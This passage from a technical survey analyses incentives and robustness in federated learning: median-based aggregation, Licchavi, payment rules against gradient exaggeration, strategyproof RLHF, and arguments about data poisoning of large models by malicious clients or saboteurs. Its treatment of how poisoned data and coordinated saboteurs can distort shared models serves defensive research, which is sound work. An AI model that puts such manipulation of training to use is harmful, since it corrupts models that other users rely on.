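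Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 equivalence theorem covers only training without a robust aggregation rule. The objection holds for rules that the server applies to the gradients, such as the trimmed mean. But the theorem does allow the unsquared penalty, which limits each client's influence and makes the shared model a geometric median of the personal models.

### When the vectors are learned models

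If clients can lie with data, a strategyproof system has to make honest labelling the best policy. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) designed Licchavi for this purpose in *Strategyproof Learning*. Like the systems above, it ties personal models to a shared one, but it penalizes differences in each parameter separately. If a client's personal model differs from the shared one by z in some parameter, the penalty for that parameter is proportional to √(δ² + z²), which is close to |z| unless z is small. Each client therefore pulls on each parameter with a limited force, and the shared model is roughly the coordinate-wise median of the personal ones. Clients with little data have a larger δ, so they pull more gently when their personal models are close to the shared one.

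The limited force also protects the other clients. Under the squared penalty, an attacker that moves the shared model far away pulls everyone's personal models along with it. Under Licchavi, a client with enough honest data gets a personal model close to its preferred one, whatever the other clients do.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, but Licchavi in general is not. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that no α limits the gain from lying for all datasets. They also proved that lying never helps a client with enough data if the learning guarantee holds and every client's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each parameter. For linear regression, the second condition requires the input features to be uncorrelated in each client's data, which is rare in real data.

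Correlation matters because the other clients' personal models react to the shared one. When their data links two parameters, moving one parameter of the shared model changes how they pull on the other. Suppose the others resist a move of (x, y) with a force of (2x + y, x + 2y), and one more client can pull on each parameter with a force of up to 1. If that client wants (1, 0) and is honest, the shared model stops at (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the client's target. If it instead labels its data with the model (0.6, −0.2), the shared model moves to that point, which is 0.447 from the target, so its strategic gain is about 1.12. The client gains because moving the second parameter slightly off target weakens the resistance on the first.

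If the other clients all had enormous datasets, their personal models would hardly change in response, and Licchavi would behave like the coordinate-wise median of fixed reports. Its incentive problem therefore comes from clients with limited data, whom personalised learning is most supposed to help. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest choosing a separate set of axes for each client to remove the correlation, but they leave open how to compute these axes and how well the approximation works.

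With many clients, one client can move the shared model only slightly, and over such a small distance the others' total loss should be nearly quadratic. For an exactly quadratic loss with matrix S, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the gain is at most 1 + crooked(S). Crookedness resembles the skewness that limits the gain under the geometric median, but it takes the axes into account and is never larger. In the example above, the crookedness is 12% and the skewness is 15%. The theorem covers only the quadratic problem, and they left for future work the proof that Licchavi with many clients comes close enough to it.

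They conclude that coordinate-wise rules are essentially more strategyproof than the geometric median. The inequality between crookedness and skewness supports this for any single matrix, but the two rules generally produce different matrices from the same clients, so the inequality doesn't prove the conclusion for every population.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried Licchavi on a small language model, adapting its last layer to tweets from 100 users during the 2016 US presidential election. Licchavi improved next-word prediction about as much as the squared penalty did. None of the users lied, so the test shows that the method is usable but not that it discourages lying.

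### Whether a client has a target vector

Both 2022 papers assume that each client has one preferred model. Farhadkhani and colleagues concede in their equivalence paper that this assumption makes little sense for a neural network, because different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the predictions.

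The smallest example has one neuron and two parameters. The network multiplies its input by b, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by a. With a = b = 1, it returns every positive input unchanged. Moving the parameters a distance of 1.12, to a = 2 and b = 0.5, leaves these outputs the same. Moving them the same distance in another direction, to a = b = 1.79, makes the network return 3.2 times its input. Moves of equal length can therefore leave the loss unchanged or change it by a very large amount.

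This undermines even the coordinate-wise median's protection. Suppose the other reports let one client move the median of a anywhere between 1.5 and 2, and the median of b anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The client has trained the model (1, 1) and wants the network to return positive inputs unchanged. If it reports (1, 1), the median is (1.5, 1), and the network multiplies positive inputs by 1.5. If it reports (2, 0.5), the median is (2, 0.5), and the network returns them unchanged. This report is hard to call a lie, because (2, 0.5) makes the same predictions as the trained model (1, 1).

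El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that equal concern for all directions is hard to justify, so they introduced the preference matrix S. Near a model with the lowest loss, S can represent how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The limit on the gain from lying then depends on how sensitive the client's loss is, as well as how spread out the reports are. If a client's loss curves 10,000 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the limit can be about 50 even when the other clients resist equally in all directions. In the one-neuron network, the loss doesn't change along the curve where ab = 1, so S is not invertible there and the theorem doesn't apply.

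The target-vector assumption is more reasonable when clients train only the last layer of a network. That layer is then a linear model, for which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the learning guarantee. The assumption also holds when people disagree about the parameters themselves, as when each moderation group wanted a particular threshold.

Whatever its preferences, a client can't move the geometric median outside its achievable set, which is small when there are many other clients and they don't tie. But a small move can still matter if the client's predictions are very sensitive to changes in that direction.

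### How client updates spread over directions

The theorem for large populations assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed while the number of clients grows. But training involves millions of parameters or more, and far fewer clients in each round. Adding more clients to each round may not be worthwhile. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) had 342,477 clients available in one of their tasks, but found that convergence generally improved little beyond 10 to 50 clients per round.

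The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such a round, although its reasoning may still apply approximately. If clients disagree in many directions, all reports are at about the same distance r from the median. One client among V others can move the median by only about r/V, so the median stays far from every report and the other clients' resistance hardly changes. As calculated earlier, the largest gain then depends mainly on the share of the total spread that lies in a single direction.

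Researchers have measured related quantities but not this share. Charles and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between clients' updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The average cosine was near zero when clients trained locally as in Federated Averaging, and larger when they sent single gradients. Li and colleagues later found the opposite pattern, probably because of the data. In their tests, the updates that agreed closely after many local steps came from clients with similar data. Their single gradients came from small random samples, whereas Charles and colleagues computed each one from all of a client's data.

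The average cosine can be zero even when clients are polarised. If half of them pull one way and half the opposite way, the positive and negative cosines cancel. The average *squared* cosine would be much more informative. Let q be that average over all pairs of clients, including each client paired with itself, with directions measured from the median. If the reports are equally far from the median, q is the sum of the squared shares of the spread, so the largest share lies between q and √q. For q = 0.01, it would be between 1% and 10%.

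Other studies found that updates occupy few directions, but they measured spread over the course of training, not among clients within a single round. *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* (2022) analysed gradients from ordinary, centralised training. The number of directions that accounted for 95% to 99% of their variation was often as low as a tenth of the number of epochs. *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) reports a similar pattern for five clients' updates pooled over 500 rounds. Successive updates can resemble one another because the model keeps moving the same way, even if the clients' updates within each round differ in many directions.

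Two studies of language models looked at LoRA, in which each client trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. *FLoRIST* (2025) examined the clients' combined change after one round in TinyLlama. In each layer, component strength fell to a negligible level within the first 6 to 10 components. *FedMomentum* (2026) found that the combined change had about as many major components as a single client's change, though it could have had many times more. The smaller components faded as training continued, which suggests the clients came to agree more. Both studies describe the sum of the clients' changes, which doesn't show how the differences between clients are distributed.

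Any figure for the likely gain is therefore an estimate. Suppose the disagreement among clients falls off across directions about as quickly as the components in TinyLlama do. If ten directions had equal shares of the spread, each would account for 10%, and a client could gain at most 0.14% by lying. If each component were half as strong as the one before, the first would account for 75% of the spread, because spread depends on squared strength. The largest gain would then be 25% if the clients formed two equal groups along that direction, or about 3.5% if they followed a bell curve.

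Even with two camps, a client in a round of 50 could move the median closer to its target by at most about 0.9% of r. Ordinary clients that care equally about all directions therefore probably gain little by lying in one round. The gain could be much larger in a federation of three or four hospitals, or for clients whose losses are very sensitive to a few directions.

### The argument that large models can't be made secure

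El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no training method can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. Such models learn from the text and behaviour of huge numbers of users, some malicious and many fake. Honest users also disagree, for instance about how to complete the sentence "vaccines are". Training repeatedly estimates an average of vectors computed from their data. Heterogeneity limits every aggregation rule, so malicious users can always distort that average in proportion to the honest users' disagreement.

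El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that this disagreement, measured as a distance, grows like the square root of the number of parameters. With 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error of the estimated average can't be guaranteed to stay below about a million.

A squared error of a million is a distance of only a thousand units, while under the same assumption the honest users' vectors can be about a million units from the centre. The error is therefore a thousandth of the disagreement, as it would be for a model with a single parameter. The squared error is huge because it adds up tiny errors over a trillion parameters. The argument doesn't address whether those errors do any harm, which depends on how the model's predictions respond to them.

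The proof also puts all the disagreement along one line, with the honest users at its two ends. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes a stricter standard for aggregation rules that compares the squared error with the largest variance in any single direction instead of the total variance. A filtering rule called CAF meets this standard with a coefficient on the order of f/(n − 2f). If the disagreement is spread evenly over d directions, the guaranteed error is smaller by a factor of up to √d. The worst case therefore requires one disagreement that dominates all the others, which is also when users gain the most by misreporting under the geometric median.

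Another objection is that large models memorise their training data. If a model fitted every user's data perfectly, all honest users' gradients would be zero, and their vectors would no longer differ. No model can do this when people give contradictory answers to the same question, so the objection is weakest for matters of opinion. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure when honest users are in the majority, have similar data, and have enough of it.

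Later work supports the core of the argument but shows that the unavoidable damage is limited. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error caused by heterogeneity remains even if malicious clients can corrupt only their data, so protecting the training code on every device doesn't remove it. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of losses including some non-convex ones, the trimmed mean with momentum keeps the error to the order of (f/n)ζ²/μ, where ζ² bounds the variance among honest clients' gradients and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The error shrinks in proportion to the malicious share f/n.

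Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared a few clients with wholly corrupted data to many clients with a few corrupted data points each. In the second case, the extra error depends on how much the data varies within each client, not on how much clients differ from one another. For the same total amount of corrupted data, wholly corrupted clients are therefore the greater threat when clients differ greatly. This favours one remedy that El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose, verifying that every account belongs to a different real person. Such checks would keep out fake accounts but wouldn't stop real people from labelling their data strategically.

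## Repeated training with self-interested clients

When every client may misreport in every round, each client's gain depends on what the others do. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no client can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under averaging, there may be no equilibrium. If clients know one another's reports and can send any vector, each can make the average equal its own target. The average can't equal two different targets at once, so clients with different targets would keep responding to each other with more extreme reports.

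### An equilibrium under averaging

Chakarov and colleagues found an equilibrium by restricting what clients can do. In their game, each of N clients estimates its true mean, a single number, from its own data and wants the server's average to be close to that true mean. A client can only multiply its estimate by a factor c, which it chooses without knowing anyone's data.

Three variances describe the situation. The clients' means vary around a common value with variance v, the common value varies around zero with variance V₀, and each client's estimate has a sampling error with variance s. If s is the same for everyone, the equilibrium factor is

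c = (1 + v/V₀) / (1 + (v + s)/(NV₀)).

Suppose there are ten clients with exact estimates, so that s = 0, and v and V₀ are both 1. Each client then multiplies its estimate by 1.82, and its expected squared error is 1.64, compared with 0.90 if all of them had been honest. Averaging largely cancels the exaggerated differences between clients but not the exaggeration of the value they have in common, so the average overshoots that value by 82%.

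Chakarov and colleagues conclude that everyone loses in this way when the clients' means differ a lot. Their conclusion should be stronger, because their formula for the error under honesty is missing a factor of 1/N. With that factor restored, each client's error in a very large federation is v under honesty and v + v²/V₀ in equilibrium, so any difference between the clients makes the equilibrium worse. For a finite number of clients with equally good data, everyone loses exactly when c is above 1, which happens when s is less than (N − 1)v.

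If the data are noisier than that, clients shrink their messages, and everyone's error is lower than if all clients were honest. Misreporting can also help if all clients have the same true mean but some have better data. In equilibrium, the clients with better data scale up their messages just enough to give the best possible estimate, which the server would not get by weighting honest messages equally.

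Clients can also be strategic about how much data to contribute. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) prove in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* that even the best equilibrium of the resulting game can be arbitrarily less efficient than cooperation.

### Charging for long updates

To discourage exaggeration in actual training, Chakarov and colleagues propose payments. A client's utility is its reward from the final model minus what it pays. In each round, a client that sends the vector m pays

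C × (‖m‖² − the average squared length of the other clients' vectors),

where C is a rate set by the server. If C is 1 and three clients send vectors with squared lengths 1, 1 and 4, the third client pays 3 and each of the others receives 1.5. The payments always sum to zero, so the server has no financial interest in large bills.

The server has to know the length of each client's vector, but secure aggregation normally hides it, and clients can't be trusted to report it truthfully. Using secure aggregation here would require something like the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier.

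The rule works because the benefit of exaggerating grows more slowly than its price. Let x be the typical length of what a client adds to its gradient by exaggerating. The client's reward rises by at most Kx, where K is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the number of clients. Its payment rises by at least Cx². If the server sets C = K/ε, the client's net gain is at most

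Kx(1 − x/ε),

so adding more than ε never pays, and the most a client can gain in one round is Kε/4. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, because it assumes that all the other clients are honest. The proof also requires every client's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed bowl.

Honest clients may have to pay too. A hospital with unusual patients tends to have long gradients, so it pays hospitals with typical patients. Halving ε doubles the rate C and so this charge. The published bound on payments omits the factor 1/ε, although the definition of C implies it.

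The rule also rewards clients for shrinking their gradients. Chakarov and colleagues assume that no client does this, but their bounds imply that many would want to. If a client whose gradient has length g sends only zeros in the last round, it saves Cg² in payments and loses at most Cεg in reward, so it gains whenever g is greater than ε. A smaller ε deters exaggeration but makes contributing nothing more attractive.

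A client can also avoid the charge by opening fake accounts. If all gradients have length g, a client that triples its gradient pays 8Cg², while one that opens two more accounts and sends its honest gradient from all three has about the same influence and pays nothing.

Chakarov and colleagues also give a proof that the gap between the model's loss and its minimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, even if every client exaggerates by up to ε. But the proof assumes that the average message is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, which is false if clients keep exaggerating. The average can be off by as much as ε, so even with more rounds, training may settle at a loss up to ε²/(2m) above the minimum, where m measures how steeply the losses curve.

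The payments were tested with three clients, each holding the data of a third of the users in a public dataset. One client scaled up its gradients while the other two were honest. In recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare, a high enough payment rate meant that the client's utility fell the more it exaggerated. In a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, exaggeration barely helped the client even without payments. The tests used neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover, but they don't show what happens when all three clients respond to each other.

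The tests used the same rate C in every round instead of the theorem's rates. With small steps, the theorem's K grows by a factor of about √2 for each remaining round, so with 100 rounds left it is about 10¹⁵ times as large. The guarantee on the total gain grows in the same way, and Chen and Wang object that this makes it worthless in long training. The growth seems to come from a loose step in the proof. Applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square distances instead gives a factor slightly below 1 per round, which keeps the guarantee on the total gain finite.

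### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang's own scheme needs no server. Clients exchange parameters with their neighbours, and after each round every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly each of them changed course. If θₜ is a client's parameter vector in round t, the measure is

‖θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁‖²,

which is zero for a client that moves at a constant speed in a straight line. The client with the larger value pays the other Cₜ times the difference. Both have already received all the vectors in the formula, so each can check the bill.

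The rate Cₜ rises during training, so the largest exaggeration worth making shrinks towards zero. Chen and Wang prove that a client's total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts, provided the other clients are honest. They also prove that the model converges to the exact optimum, because the exaggeration vanishes.

However, convergence may be slow. The squared distance to the optimum is guaranteed to fall like 1/Tᵛ, where T is the number of rounds and v is here an exponent between 1/2 and 2/3 that sets how fast the steps shrink. With v = 0.55, the value used in a test on handwritten characters, a tenfold reduction can take 66 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many at the 1/T rate that Chakarov and colleagues give.

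In the tests, five clients formed a ring, and two of them manipulated their gradients. Without payments, both exaggerating the gradients and adding noise to them raised the two clients' average utility. A high enough payment rate made honesty their best choice. Payments also reduced the damage to the model's accuracy when the two clients chose the manipulation that benefited them most. But the payment rate in this comparison only about doubles over 10,000 rounds, whereas the theorem requires it to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

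### Changing what the server rewards

An operator can also influence clients through the scores it publishes. Kim and colleagues simulated 30 clients that learned to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, while the platform published the model's accuracy on only five of those classes. When 30% of the clients ignored the other five classes, the published accuracy rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the neglected classes fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, so an operator who watched only the published and overall accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

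Giving the neglected classes more weight in the score reduced the harm from gaming. In a related test, gaming lowered accuracy on those classes by 5.2 percentage points when the score ignored them, and by 2.9 points when they made up 60% of it. Auditing a quarter of the clients was enough to estimate the relative loss with a typical random error of about one percentage point.

In a more abstract simulation, making penalties five times as strong raised welfare only from 0.316 to 0.340, compared with 0.952 when nobody gamed the score. The clients in all these tests followed fixed scripts, so the results measure the damage that gaming does but don't show that a better score or a stronger penalty would persuade clients to stop.

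### Why exaggeration alone doesn't move a median

Chakarov and colleagues also tried the coordinate-wise median in place of the average and found that scaling up a gradient had less effect. This is to be expected, because training settles where the aggregate of the gradients is zero. With an odd number of clients, the coordinate-wise median is zero if, in every coordinate, fewer than half of the gradients are positive and fewer than half are negative. Multiplying a gradient by a positive factor doesn't change any signs, so it doesn't change where training can settle.

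With the geometric median too, a client has to change the direction of its gradients, not just their size, to shift the point where training comes to rest. Training rests where the geometric median of the gradients is zero. This happens when the unit vectors along the gradients cancel, and those vectors depend only on direction. Exaggeration can still change the route that training takes, and it can have some lasting effect when gradients are noisy or there are several resting points.

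Suppose each client's loss is the squared distance from the model to its target. If clients only scale their gradients, training with small steps ends at the geometric median of their targets, whatever factors they choose. A client can do better by computing its gradients as if it had a different target. In the earlier three-client example, the client whose target is (0, 2) can act in every round as if its target were (0, 3). Training then ends 1 unit from its true target instead of 1.155.

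In this case, repeating the same lie every round produces the same final model as if the clients had reported their targets once, with that false target among them, so repetition doesn't increase the gain. Changing the lie from round to round doesn't help either, because the client can hold the model only at points in its achievable set, and it can reach all of them with a constant lie. Losses with other shapes may behave differently.

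This argument covers only one lying client. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry about a vicious cycle when many clients lie, but they don't work out an equilibrium for the geometric median, and nobody else seems to have published one. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026) proves that when a median-based rule chooses among facility sites on a line, honesty is an equilibrium even against groups that lie together. In the plane, the three-client example has an equilibrium in which two clients lie and both end up worse off than if everyone were honest. It is unknown how common such outcomes are in larger federations.

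### A median for human feedback

Medians can also discourage misreporting without payments when people supply judgements instead of gradients. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare pairs of outputs, and a developer trains a model to produce the kind of output they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who disagree and want the trained model to suit their own preferences.

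Each output has d known features, such as politeness or length. A labeller's reward from an output is a weighted sum of these features, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward over all k labellers. Each labeller compares n pairs of outputs, and the developer estimates the labeller's weights from the answers.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeller cares only about feature 1 and a second only about feature 2. Output A has the features (½, ½) and output B has (¾, 0). Honest answers give the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average reward is ½ for A and ⅜ for B, and the model learns to produce A. If the first labeller answers as if it disliked feature 2, with weights (1, −1), B has the higher average and the model learns to produce B instead. The first labeller's true reward then rises from ½ to ¾, while the second's falls from ½ to 0. Kleine Buening and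 colleagues prove that, with an existing method based on average reward, a single strategic labeller can bring the true average reward close to zero.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof treats the outputs as candidates in an election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on voting then implies that a strategyproof method either follows one fixed labeller or always chooses between the same two outputs.

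This is far worse than the coordinate-wise median, whose total distance is at most 1.547 times the minimum. But the server in that problem can return any vector and clients want it to be close to their targets, whereas voters in an election may rank the candidates in any order.

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the 1/k limit by assuming that the model can set each feature's average level independently of the others. The example violates this assumption, because no output combines ¾ of feature 1 with ½ of feature 2. When the assumption holds, the best model for any set of weights raises every feature with a positive weight as far as possible and lowers every feature with a negative one. If the developer uses the coordinate-wise median of the labellers' weights, the labellers in effect take a majority vote on each feature, so a labeller has no reason to misstate its preferences.

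In practice the developer has only estimates of the weights, so the method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for error:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make the observed answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, form a set of all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the answers.
3. Pick one weight vector from each labeller's set and take their coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians from all possible picks.
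4. Judge each possible model by its lowest average reward under any of these medians, and choose the model for which this is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic one, and it makes the developer less likely to choose models that look good only because the comparisons provide little information about them.

Estimation errors can change which weight is the median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. A labeller's gain from misreporting is at most of the order of

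κ√(d/n),

apart from logarithmic factors, with a high probability that the developer can choose. Here κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the models the developer might choose. The comparisons have to cover all possible models, because a lie could lead to any of them. The gain goes to zero as each labeller makes more comparisons.

If the labellers are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

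√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also has a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term comes from using the median of the labellers' weights instead of their average, and the second from estimation errors. If we ignore constants and coverage, the two terms are equal when n = k³. For 100 labellers, that is a million comparisons each. This is only an upper bound, but it gives little assurance for datasets of realistic size.

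The first term also depends on the median and average weights being close in a large population. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature the weight 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1, so the model raises the feature, even though the average weight is −0.34. Adding more labellers in the same proportions doesn't correct this.

### Saboteurs and strategic clients together

Payments can influence only clients that care about money. Under the rule of Chakarov and colleagues, a saboteur that sends an enormous vector owes an enormous sum, but only after the vector has ruined the average. Chen and Wang exclude saboteurs from their analysis and note that a saboteur could even earn money by always using very small gradients. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise consider only strategic labellers and leave corrupted comparisons to a separate line of research. None of these three works analyses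 a rule for both self-interested clients and saboteurs.

For a single round with the coordinate-wise median, however, the results on strategyproofness and robustness can be combined. Strategyproofness holds whatever the other clients report, so strategic clients have no reason to lie even if some of the others are saboteurs. If the strategic clients report honestly, the server can count them as honest when it applies the robustness bounds, and only the saboteurs have to be a minority. This requires that each strategic client acts alone and wants the median to be as close as possible to the update it computed from its data.

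The robustness and incentive results for the geometric median don't directly combine. The robustness bounds assume that a majority of clients are honest, but strategic clients may have a reason to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' limit on that incentive assumes that the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution, and saboteurs can deliberately violate this assumption.

Suppose a large number of clients differ equally in all directions, so that lying gains them almost nothing. Saboteurs who make up 1% of the total place their reports along one line through the median, half on each side, at a thousandth of the typical distance. Reports that close strongly resist sideways movement of the median. The ratio L between the largest and smallest resistance rises from 1 to about 11, and the largest relative gain from lying rises to about 81%. A few saboteurs can thus undo the limit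 on the relative gain. However, they only make the median harder to move, so the distance at stake becomes no larger and no one has much more to gain in absolute terms.
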